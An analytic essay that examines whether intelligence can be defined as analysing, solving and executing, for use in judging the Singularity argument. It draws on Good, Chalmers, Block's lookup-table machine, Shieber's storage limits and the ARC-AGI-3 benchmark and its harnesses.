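# Human-level intelligence: defining intelligence as analysing, solving and executing

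## The Singularity argument and a three-part definition of intelligence

The technological Singularity, also called an intelligence explosion, is a hypothetical runaway growth of machine intelligence that would begin once machines could design machines better than themselves. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) traces the word to a 1983 article by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and says it became widely used through a later essay by Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Most versions of the argument include a stage at which machines reach "human-level intelligence". Judging the argument first requires a definition of intelligence, because whether machines have reached that stage, or ever will, depends on what intelligence is.

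### Good's argument and its first step

The statistician I. J. Good described the idea of the Singularity before it had that name. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, used the term "ultraintelligent" for a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would design machines better than any human engineer could, and those machines could design still better ones. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

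That definition sets the bar above the cleverest person in every intellectual activity and does not mention human level. Good brings human level in when he answers an objection. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good granted that a machine of merely ordinary attainments would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that whoever could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He gave no basis for the factor of two and no test for ordinary attainments. An earlier sketch, Good (1962), had marked the levels by creature: first a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then at many times the expense a baby, then for a little more money a baby Newton, which people could educate and ask to design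 its successor. These comparisons are vivid but do not provide a unit of measurement.

Chalmers put the argument into a form that makes the steps easier to inspect:

1. There will be AI, by which he means artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

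It follows that there will be AI++. Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He makes an exception for "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision to stop, which would keep intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others. Good's reasoning about design supports the step from AI+ to AI++. The phrase "human level" appears in the first step, where defining it as "as intelligent as an average human" doesn't help anyone who is unsure what "intelligent" means. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) likewise begin their version with the claim that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100.

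Chalmers acknowledges the gap. He assumes for simplicity that some measure assigns a value of intelligence to any system, and he later considers a version of the argument that doesn't use the word. His two main reasons for believing the opening step don't need a definition either. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually simulate it closely enough to reproduce approximate patterns of human behaviour, which will give them AI. A faithful copy would have the same level of intelligence as the original, so this reason doesn't depend on what that level consists of. The second is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. This is a reason to think machines can reach that level, but it gives no way to recognise one that has, so a machine that isn't a copy of a brain would have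 to be tested some other way.

Without a definition of human-level intelligence, forecasts about it are hard to check. Chalmers lists several forecasts, including Good's of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's (made in 1996) of a singularity by 2021, and Kurzweil's of human-level AI by 2030. Nobody can judge Kurzweil's forecast without first saying what would count as human-level AI. Eden (2016) reached a similar view in *The Singularity Controversy*, after several years of bringing supporters and critics together. He observed that textbooks tend to identify AI with whatever problems look difficult but solvable at the time of writing, so the meaning shifts each time a program beats a chess champion or wins a quiz show. Researchers then fall back on a comparison with humans, and so face all the disagreements about what human intelligence is.

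### What kind of definition would help

People who ask for "the definition" of intelligence may want different things. A descriptive definition reports how speakers use a word, so a mismatch with usage counts against it. A stipulative definition assigns a meaning, which need not match earlier use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) illustrates stipulation with an invented word, "raimex", defined as a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. "Raimexes are rational" is then certain purely because of how the word was defined, and whether any raimexes exist is still an open question. Many useful definitions fall between reporting and stipulating. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for keeping the central uses of a word and stipulating the rest to suit a purpose.

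An operational definition states which observations or measurements decide whether a term applies. The idea comes from the physicist Percy Bridgman, who produced pressures so extreme that every known gauge failed, and so had to ask how he could know what pressure he had reached. His favourite example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), was length. A ruler can measure a table, but the distance to the moon has to be worked out from the time light takes to get there and back. Bridgman held that these are strictly two concepts, and that the only practical reason to give them one name is that the two methods agree wherever both can be used. He also warned that a word can still sound meaningful far outside the range where anyone can measure what it stands for. That warning may well apply to "far above human level", as Eden notes that IQ scores would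 become meaningless for minds so far beyond ours.

Few people now defend operationalism as a theory of what words mean. According to notes on the philosopher Carl Hempel from Michigan Tech, this is partly because a scientific term often has several alternative tests, each of which works only within a limited range of conditions. That is a good argument against equating intelligence with a score, but anyone defining intelligence still needs to name a test for it.

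In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the AI researcher Pei Wang distinguishes the dictionary definition of a concept from a working definition, which a researcher proposes for a purpose. He judges working definitions by Carnap's four requirements: similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Applied to the Singularity dispute, similarity means that the definition must fit clear cases: it has to count a normal adult as intelligent and should not count a program that sorts a list. Exactness means that the definition must lead to a measurement, which it cannot do if it relies on "mind", "thinking" or "consciousness", because these words are at least as hard to define as "intelligence".

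A definition of intelligence must also not settle the question by its wording, which matters more here than in most disputes. Defining intelligence as a capacity of living brains makes the Singularity impossible, while defining it as speed of calculation makes machines superhuman since the mid-twentieth century, and we learn nothing about machines from either. Wang rejects brain-only definitions because they turn "intelligence" and "human intelligence" into one concept. It also helps to test a definition against imaginary cases, because the argument concerns machines that may not exist yet. A definition could classify every existing animal and program correctly and still misclassify those machines.

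### The three-part definition

One possible definition of intelligence is the ability to analyse a problem, solve it and execute the solution. This is a working definition, with no particular author's authority behind it. Analysing means turning a situation into a stated problem with a goal, some facts and a set of permitted moves. Solving means finding steps that would lead from the facts to the goal. Executing means carrying out those steps and getting the result.

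Suppose a bicycle will not shift gear. The rider clicks the lever, and the chain stays on the small cog at the back instead of climbing to the next one. The complaint "my bike is broken" is too vague to solve, so she first analyses the problem. She turns the pedals by hand and watches the derailleur (the arm that pushes the chain sideways), which moves a little at each click, but not far enough. It moves freely when she pulls on the bare cable, so it has not seized, and the metal tab that holds it looks straight. The likely cause is a slack cable. Her analysis also includes what she has to work with, which is one hex key and no spare parts, and her goal, which is for the chain to move up one cog per click.

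The solution is a short plan to turn the adjuster at the end of the cable half a turn to add tension, test the gears, and repeat. If the adjuster runs out of thread, the next step is to loosen the clamp bolt, pull the cable tight and clamp it again. Then she has to carry out the plan, and she could strip the bolt or turn the adjuster the wrong way. If she adds so much tension that the chain skips a cog, she backs off a quarter turn. If the gears still don't shift, the diagnosis was probably wrong, and she starts again, knowing that adding tension didn't fix the problem.

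Someone can do some of the parts without the others. A friend on the telephone may supply the plan without touching the bicycle. An apprentice may follow written instructions perfectly without knowing what was wrong. Similarly, the sorting program carries out a solution, but a programmer analysed the problem and devised the method. This is a principled reason to exclude such programs under the three-part definition.

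### Its relatives

Mathematics students have been taught nearly the same division since 1945, when the Hungarian mathematician George Pólya told them in *How to Solve It* to understand the problem, devise a plan, carry out the plan and examine the solution. The University of San Diego's *George Pólya’s Four Steps to Problem Solving* breaks the first step, which corresponds to analysing, into questions about what is given, what the goal is and whether there is enough information to find a solution. The last step, examining the solution, has no counterpart in the three-part definition unless it is counted as part of executing, as when the rider tests each half turn.

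In AI, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon made the division mechanical. They described a problem as a space of possible states, with a starting state, a goal and a set of moves between states. Analysing the problem means setting up this space, and solving it means searching for a path from the starting state to the goal. In the bicycle example, the states are the cable settings and the moves are turns of the adjuster. The wording closest to the three-part definition is in the standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, in which a simple problem-solving agent formulates a problem, searches for a sequence of actions and executes it.

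Other definitions keep only the solving part. According to Wang, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, defined intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems. Omohundro's *What is intelligence?* (2011) defines it as "the ability to solve problems using limited resources" and concentrates on precisely specified problems, for which somebody has already done the analysing. The limit on resources matters because many hard tasks become easy with unlimited computation. The three-part definition has no such limit, so a machine that fixed the gears by trying every possible setting for a year would satisfy that definition.

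In *A Theory of Intelligences*, the biologist Michael Hochberg (2024) bases his theory on two capacities, solving and planning. Solving means resolving the uncertainty immediately at hand, and planning means splitting a complex goal into a sequence of subgoals. Solving alone is enough for some goals, but a planner who can identify the most promising path gets nowhere without being able to solve anything along it. Hochberg describes the process as a sequence from goal to path to result. A capable system interprets and reformulates the problem to find a path, then predicts and checks for errors on the way to the result, and may go back if the check fails. Because it allows this return, his account fits the bicycle example better than a fixed sequence of three parts does.

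The three-part definition omits learning, which some similar definitions include. The Open University compares Patrick Winston's definition, based on perception, reasoning and action, with Richard Bellman's, based on decision making, problem solving and learning. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, starts from an agent that chooses the best actions given its sensations, memories and goals, and treats lifelong learning as a separate level above this. Under the three-part definition, a system that repaired gears well but never improved would still count as intelligent about gears. Whether this is a flaw in the definition depends partly on whether the problems are new to the system.

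### Why it appeals

The definition leaves out consciousness. Philosophers such as John Searle have argued that a program could produce all the right outputs and understand nothing. Chalmers sets that objection aside by stipulating that, for his argument, behaviour alone measures intelligence, since systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. The three-part definition also judges intelligence by behaviour, so Searle could agree that a robot had fixed a bicycle's gears and still deny that it understood bicycles.

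The definition also lends itself to testing, since an observer can check whether the chain moves. But it is not yet an operational definition. It names three things to look for without specifying which problems to set, how often the system must succeed, how long it may take or how much help it may have. Two people could therefore accept the definition and still disagree about whether a given machine meets it. It does provide a framework for specifying these details, which "as intelligent as an average human" does not.

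The three-part definition includes executing as well as analysing and solving. This suits the Singularity argument, in which a better design has an effect only when it becomes a working machine. If an AI system designed a superior successor but every attempt to build and train it failed, the intelligence explosion would stop there.

### Human-level and humanlike

People often confuse *human-level* with *humanlike*. A human-level system performs as well as humans do, by whatever method, while a humanlike system works the way humans do, however well or badly it performs. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, call the two logically independent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by examining vast numbers of positions, which no grandmaster does. A crude early simulation of a brain could be entirely humanlike and still fail to add two numbers.

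Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and that people would probably build it in their own image. But his definition requires neither, because it concerns only performance. The simulated brain in Chalmers' argument is a case where a humanlike design would produce human-level performance.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu want a definition based on likeness to humans. They object that a definition by performance gives engineers no guidance about what to build. They present their own definition as a stipulation and add that rival definitions may answer different questions. Their objection seems fair against anyone who uses the three-part definition as a research plan. It has much less force here, because the Singularity argument depends on what machines can do, above all on whether they can design better machines. A machine that did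 so by methods wholly unlike ours would start Good's chain just as well. So under the three-part definition, a human-level machine analyses, solves and executes as well as humans do, by any method. The definition leaves open which humans and which problems to use for the comparison.

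## Analysing: turning a situation into a problem

A finished analysis has a starting state, a set of permitted actions and a goal. It also needs a test of success, so that the solver knows when she has reached the goal. The cyclist with the slack gear cable had an easy test, which was to click the lever and look. A test is harder to find when the situation comes with only a vague aim.

In *Problem-Solving and Intelligence*, Hambrick, Burgoyne and Altmann define a problem as a goal that is not immediately attainable. Following other psychologists, they distinguish well-structured problems from ill-structured ones. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle is well-structured. A player moves three disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The instructions give the starting position, the allowed moves and the goal, so the player has almost nothing to analyse.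 Planning for retirement is ill-structured because the planner has to decide how much money is enough and what sort of life it should pay for before any arithmetic helps.

### The mutilated chessboard

Even a fully stated puzzle can still need analysing. The philosopher Max Black published a famous example in 1946. A chessboard has 64 squares, and a domino covers two neighbouring squares. Removing two diagonally opposite corner squares leaves 62. Can 31 dominoes cover them exactly?

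The obvious method is to try placing dominoes until the board is full. The search starts with the bare board, and each move lays a domino on two free neighbouring squares. A complete chessboard can be covered by 32 dominoes in 12,988,816 ways, and a program that simply tries placements on the cut board will build vast numbers of partial coverings that fail only near the end. It has to rule them all out before it can answer "no".

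Opposite corners of a chessboard have the same colour, so cutting off the two white corners leaves 32 black squares and 30 white ones. Each domino always covers one square of each colour. Thirty-one dominoes would cover 31 white squares, but only 30 remain, so they cannot cover the board. The same argument works on a board with a million squares, where trying placements would be hopeless.

Once someone changes the representation, counting colours instead of placing dominoes, there is hardly anything left to solve. The colouring could count as part of either the analysing or the solving. If the analysis was complete as soon as the puzzle had a start, some moves and a goal, the colouring is a step in the proof. If analysing means finding a better statement of the problem, the colouring is part of the analysis. A tester who marked the two separately would have to decide which one included the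 colouring, and the marks would depend on her decision. They would also depend on how she drew the board, because a real chessboard shows the colours and plain squared paper doesn't.

The trick doesn't generalise very far either. Suppose someone removes the two black squares next to a white corner square, and two white squares elsewhere. The board still has 30 squares of each colour, but no domino can cover the corner. A good representation for one question may be a poor one for the next, so choosing one is a skill that people need repeatedly.

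### Problems nobody has posed

Black's puzzle was already stated as a question. The three-part definition also begins with "a problem", so it applies only after somebody has noticed one and thinks it worth solving. Bruiger (2021) argues in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* that solving problems is a different skill from finding, setting or defining the ones worth solving. A chemist who solves everything her colleagues bring her, but has never had a research question of her own, would fully meet the three-part definition. Most people would still say that she lacks something, whether or not they would call it intelligence.

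Most tests would not detect a lack of this ability, because the tester has already done much of the analysing. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of nonverbal intelligence, each item is a grid of patterns with one missing. The test-taker has to work out the rule, but the designer has fixed the goal and the possible answers. Mathematics benchmarks for AI also supply the question. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, object that such tests reward competence at well-specified tasks, while human intelligence often shows most clearly when goals conflict and information is incomplete. They mostly assert this rather than demonstrate it. Still, a high score on stated problems is evidence of skill with unstated ones only if the two abilities are correlated.

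In people, analysing and solving go together to some extent. Psychologists test "complex problem-solving" by asking people to work out how an unfamiliar system behaves. In one such test, MicroDYN, the test-taker varies some inputs, watches how the outputs change, and then tries to bring the outputs to a level that the tester specifies. The labels are mostly meaningless, so prior knowledge is little help. Hambrick and colleagues report a meta-analysis of 47 studies that found a correlation of 0.43 between complex problem-solving and intelligence. They suspect that broader measures of both would correlate much more strongly. But the tester sets the goal in MicroDYN, and a correlation among people is weak evidence about machines, which may have one ability without the other.

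### Deciding what is relevant

The cyclist also had to ignore the weather, the paint and the height of the saddle. Explaining how she knew to do so is harder than it looks.

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969, while trying to describe actions in formal logic. They found that they had to write down what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. From "turning the adjuster tightens the cable", a program cannot deduce that the tyres still hold air afterwards unless someone adds that fact. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, listing everything that stays the same could take nearly 100,000 statements. Logicians have since found compact ways to say that everything else stays as it was, which largely solves the problem in its original form.

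Philosophers use the same name for a wider problem: how to pick out the relevant facts without first examining all the others. Daniel Dennett illustrated it with a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room containing a bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon carrying the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon. The designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. It is still working through irrelevant ones, such as whether moving the wagon will change the colour of the walls, when the bomb explodes.

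Nobody has a general procedure for deciding what is relevant, so people rely on experience. A mechanic who has seen a hundred slack cables checks the cable first, and may overlook a rare fault that looks similar. A machine could rely on experience too, so the frame problem doesn't prove that machines cannot analyse. It does suggest that skill at analysing familiar situations may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

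### Can finding a problem be posed as a problem?

A defender of the three-part definition can answer Bruiger by treating "find something worth working on" as a problem itself. The chemist starts from what she knows about her field. Her permitted actions are reading, asking and experimenting, and her goal is a question that is open, important and within her reach. Someone who is good at finding problems is then good at solving this one. Hambrick and colleagues would presumably agree, since they argue that all cognitive activity can be seen as problem-solving, and that in an ill-structured problem the solver has to generate the goal as well as a way to reach it.

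But if the chemist arrived at her new problem by analysing a broader situation, we can ask who posed the problem in that situation, and so on without end. The regress stops only at a goal that nobody reached by analysis. For living things, an obvious candidate is the need to stay alive, to which Bruiger traces an organism's purposes. He adds that a machine that isn't an artificial organism has only the intelligence of its creators.

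That last step doesn't seem to follow. Suppose an employer tells a new manager to increase sales, and she discovers that customers cannot find the shop. She found the problem herself, even though her employer supplied the aim. A machine with the standing aim of designing a better machine could find problems in the same way, so the regress does not refute the reply.

The reply is weaker on the test of success. The cyclist can see whether the chain moves, but it may take decades to learn whether the chemist's research question was important, and people who disagree about what matters will disagree about whether it was a good one. The three-part definition can include problem finding, but it then loses much of its main practical advantage, which is that an observer can check the result.

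### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) leaves far more of the analysing to the test-taker than most AI benchmarks do. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by Mike Knoop and the AI researcher François Chollet, and presents 135 small turn-based games, called environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, she can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells her what the keys do, what the shapes are or what counts as winning. The designers ban letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Each game begins with an easy level that serves as a wordless tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Pressing keys at random is little use, because the designers set a threshold that random play should solve a level no more than once in 10,000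 attempts.

In ARC-AGI-1, an earlier benchmark in the series, the test-taker sees a few examples of a change to a grid and has to apply the same rule to a new grid. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), which presents recordings of people thinking aloud as they play ARC-AGI-3, points out that players must discover both how a game works and what completes a level. The foundation divides the task into exploring, modelling the environment, setting goals, and planning and executing. The first three together produce what analysing is supposed to produce, and the last corresponds to solving and executing.

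The tester still does part of the analysis. The foundation's standard prompt at launch began, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The model has to discover what counts as winning, but it doesn't have to notice that there is a problem or decide whether the game is worth playing.

Ten members of the public tried each game without instructions, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they played it. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this criterion, and doesn't mean that an ordinary person solves them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

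The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If the median person who completed a level took *h* actions and a machine takes *a*, the machine scores

(*h* / *a*)²

for that level, with a cap slightly above the human figure. A machine that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Thinking between moves is free, so the score rewards a machine for working out the game from few trials. The foundation also estimates how few actions each game would take someone who already understood it. It treats the difference between that number and the best first attempt as the cost of exploring and learning the rules. Under the three-part definition, that difference is roughly the price of analysing, measured in moves.

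In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, the highest of the leading models. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on its harness.

### Who did the analysing?

A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model sees at each turn, what it keeps from earlier turns and which tools it can use. Some harnesses include the analysis that the model would otherwise have to do. The foundation published one that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying the moves of human players. People did all the analysing and solving, so the machine only executes. The foundation published it to show why it will not report scores on those games.

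A harness from Duke University, which lets a model write code to search through its own earlier moves, is a less clear case. In a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it, but in another game it scored 0% with or without it. The foundation concludes that the model could perceive the games well enough and needed a strategy, which the harness builders had supplied. The failure in the second game supports this, because a model that had become better at analysing in general should have made some progress there too.

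Astra's two scores have a different explanation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both set-ups. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. OpenAI had complained in July that the official harness discarded private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. When it changed both settings, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but its explanation is plausible, because a player who forgets the reason for each move has to keep analysing the same game.

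Neither of those settings gives a model any information about the games, so the headline of TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* seems too strong. Astra had to work out the rules and goals itself, and the adapter helped it to keep what it had worked out. On this reading, the 37-point gap mostly measures how much of its analysis Astra lost when it had to rely on its own notes. TNW points out that Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best Standard score. That is good evidence that memory mattered more than extra thinking, but not that people did the analysing. TNW is more convincing when it criticises reports, including its own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% on the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness, because that difference reflects both a better model and a better memory.

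Which score is fairer depends on the comparison. The Standard harness tests all companies' models under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI (artificial general intelligence) should succeed under those conditions. For a comparison with people, the adapter is arguably closer to the human players' conditions, since they could remember their own reasoning. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) treats a change in the description or observations an agent receives as a new environment specification, even when the underlying task is the same. By that definition, the puzzle on squared paper and the puzzle on a coloured chessboard have different environment specifications.

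Astra's notes show it choosing representations. ARC Prize found that the model turned the coloured grids into a compact shorthand for objects, rules and coordinates, and wrote plans as ordered lists of changes to particular mechanisms. In a separate trial with a harness that let it run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and for moving guards. Once a leading model had worked out a game's mechanics, it generally played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected machines to need many more actions than people even in games they could solve. With the adapter, and at its highest reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Analysing therefore seems to have been the main obstacle in these games.

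Some of the analysing could also have happened in training. The foundation believes this affected its earlier benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for ARC-AGI puzzles in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the code. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 deliberately differ from the public ones, which makes such preparation harder. But a company could still generate many similar games and train a model on them, so that part of the analysis would be done before the model played the real ones. ARC Prize does not discuss whether OpenAI did anything like this with Astra.

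Reports of high scores have since become more common. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in its own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), a November article on the Brazilian technology site TecStudio, reports that OpenAI's next version of Astra reached 100% and that ARC Prize confirmed the score. The article doesn't name the harness. It also relays complaints from users that the model interrupts long tasks to ask strange questions and repeats steps in loops. These complaints are anecdotal, but they could be true even if the model's score is perfect. ARC Prize cautions that the games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, and it doesn't claim that the September model was AGI. A designer has already set the goal of each game, whereas a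 person given a vague request at work may have to decide what the goal should be.

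## Solving: finding an answer, and what it shows about intelligence

Newell and Simon described solving as a search through possible states. This description covers most ways of finding an answer, but some take far more work than others.

Suppose a bicycle lock has four dials, each numbered 0 to 9. A thief can try every setting from 0000 upwards, which takes up to 10,000 tries. This is exhaustive search, and it needs no knowledge of locks. On some cheap locks, a thief who pulls on the shackle can feel each dial catch at the right number, so he can set the dials one at a time, in at most 40 tries. This is guided search, and AI researchers call a clue like the catch a heuristic. The owner remembers the number and opens the lock on the first try. With a fifth dial, exhaustive search would take up to 100,000 tries and guided search up to 50, while the owner would have one more digit to remember.

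All of these methods open the lock, so someone who sees only the open lock can't tell which one was used. Counting the tries would help, much as ARC-AGI-3 counts moves, but many AI tests record only the answer. Even if we know that the owner remembered the number, we can't tell whether they found it themselves or read it off a card that came with the lock.

### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block built an argument on this gap between answers and methods. It starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block thought human judges were too easy to fool and too likely to reject an intelligent machine for an odd style. He therefore replaced the test with a stronger definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks.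 By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than somebody else.

Block then described a machine that meets this definition. A typist can produce only a finite number of texts in an hour. In his thought experiment, a large team lists every possible hour-long conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible, perhaps by writing what his Aunt Bertha would say. The judge types a sentence, and the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one, and types its second line. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and types the fourth line of one of them, and so on for the hour.

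The machine has a sensible reply to anything, but it only matches text. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, someone on the team thought of that pun. Block concludes that a capacity for sensible behaviour isn't enough for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

The list would be enormous. There are 30¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁷⁷, texts of 1,000 characters that use 30 symbols. Most of them are gibberish, and Block's estimate counts only meaningful sentences. He assumes that there are 10¹⁵ such sentences, a figure he admits is arbitrary, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) lets the judge type up to 500 characters at a time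 and arrives at about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries.

One objection is that Block has merely changed the meaning of "intelligent", since we normally judge intelligence by what people do. Block answers with the example of a chess player called Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once, playing black against one and white against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. He seems brilliant until we learn his method, and then we change our minds about him without feeling that we have changed what "intelligent" means.

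Adding "execute" to the definition doesn't avoid the problem. Block argues that a robot's senses could have limited resolution, so only a finite number of sequences of sights and sounds could reach it in a given time. A team could in principle list a suitable movement for each sequence.

Whether Block's machine solves problems depends on what "solve" means in the three-part definition. If it means returning a correct answer, the machine solves everything in its list. If it means finding the answer, the team did the solving and the machine only executes. The definition excluded the sorting program for the same reason. But to apply the second meaning, the tester has to know how the machine works and can't rely on its behaviour alone.

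### Too large to exist

A natural reply is that nobody could build the machine. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation such a machine could survive. He estimates that speech carries about 16.7 bits of information a second. Each further bit doubles the number of possible conversations, so a store of *N* bits lasts about

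log₂(*N*) / 16.7 seconds.

Shieber generously allows one bit in every Planck volume, a unit far smaller than any particle. A store the size of the universe could then hold enough replies for 37 seconds of conversation, and one with ten times the radius would add barely half a second. If the machine can retrieve replies no faster than light, the limit falls to about 27 seconds. A store one mile in radius, with a terabit in each cubic centimetre, would hold enough for 5.6 seconds.

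Block answers that his machine only needs to be conceivable, because a claim about what intelligence *is* should hold for imaginary machines too. Similarly, a definition of life that counted paper clips as living would be wrong however few paper clips there were. This seems right for definitions, but Shieber's calculation still helps us interpret evidence from real machines, because one that converses sensibly for an hour cannot be working from a complete list.

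Block also suggests that a smaller list plus "a bag of tricks" might fool most people, which would make the list's size less of an obstacle. McDermott is rightly sceptical. Tricks that made the list small enough to build while keeping every reply sensible would have to handle grammar, meaning and changes of topic, so they would not be trivial.

Even so, a tester needs a reason to generalise from the questions she asked to the ones she didn't. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) gives one. Suppose a competent system must be able to handle at least half of all possible questions, and a tester picks questions at random and passes any system that gets more than three quarters of them right. The chance of passing an incompetent system is then below e^(−*k*/16) for *k* questions, a bound of about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

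The inference works only if the questions are a random sample that nobody could have prepared for. A public benchmark is a fixed list, and a system could easily store the answers to 500 known questions. The size of Block's list therefore doesn't rule out memorised answers on the tests that AI companies usually report.

### Compact methods

Another reply adds a condition to the definition. Shieber grants that Block's machine is conceivable, and considers requiring that a system reply sensibly without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. The lock example shows the difference, because a thief who knows about the catch needs only one short rule, however many dials the lock has.

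Block had considered a similar amendment, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett urged on him, and raised several objections. It is a condition on what happens inside the system, so anyone who accepts it has conceded his main point. It may also exclude people, because human brains may only postpone the exponential growth for long enough to get by. And it looks like a patch for one counterexample when others may follow. Shieber replies convincingly to the last objection that the machine bothered us because it had memorised everything, and that a limit on storage rules out exactly that.

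Conceding Block's point does little harm to the three-part definition, which does not have to be purely about behaviour. But it makes testing harder, because a tester would have to either inspect the machine or rely on Shieber's calculation that no machine could store a complete list of responses for a long enough unrehearsed test.

### If behaviour is all that matters

Some people reject Block's verdict on the machine. Shieber compares intelligence to fluency in Italian. If Pietro has talked to you for an hour in perfect Italian, it makes no sense to say he is only pretending to be fluent. Block's side treats intelligence more like a cold, which has a hidden cause, so a boy can cough convincingly without having a cold.

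McDermott goes further and asks why the list must be unintelligent. He imagines that cognitive scientists one day write a program that thinks as Aunt Bertha does. In an hour it can pass through only a finite number of states, so another program could mechanically convert it into a gigantic table of those states and their replies. The table would give the same replies as the program, so if we called the program intelligent, he argues, we have no clear reason not to call the table intelligent too. He thinks our intuition goes wrong because we look at the trivial routine that searches the table and ignore the table itself.

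This weakens the toaster comparison. But in McDermott's story, every entry came from a program that could already think, much as Jones's moves came from the grandmasters. The dispute may not have an answer, since it depends on whether we want "intelligent" to describe the replies or their source.

Where a machine's answers come from matters for the Singularity, though Chalmers may be right that its outputs alone would transform the world. An intelligence explosion needs answers that nobody has yet, so somebody or something has to find them. A lookup table could contain a working design for a better machine only if whoever filled it had already found that design or had been extremely lucky.

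### The calculator and the chess program

Unlike Block's machine, a pocket calculator uses a short procedure to multiply any two eight-digit numbers, of which there are about 8 × 10¹⁵ ordered pairs. It easily meets the storage condition, and it often returns products that nobody has asked for before. Yet few people would call it intelligent, even about arithmetic. So requiring compactness rules out Block's counterexample but doesn't capture what people mean by intelligence.

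The calculator lacks breadth, and it also cannot improve. A pupil who has learned to multiply in the past few years may learn to take square roots next month, but a calculator without a square-root function will never acquire one. The main weakness of the three-part definition is probably that it scores answers and omits learning, so the pupil and the calculator get the same mark for the same correct product.

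Chess programs show the weakness more clearly. A strong program uses guided search, looking ahead through possible moves and scoring the positions it reaches. Deep Blue's engineers wrote most of its scoring rules themselves, with help from grandmasters, while DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and learned to score positions by playing against itself. If two such programs played equally well, the definition would not distinguish between them, even though only one had learned its skill.

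But being given a skill doesn't always count against a system's intelligence. Block points out that our intelligence is still ours even though it is largely our parents' work, and that a machine equipped with general methods of learning and problem solving would have intelligence of its own. Similarly, if an engineer copies the trained AlphaZero onto a second computer, it would be odd to call only the original intelligent, even though the copy has never played a training game. A system's history seems to matter less than its ability to acquire new skills.

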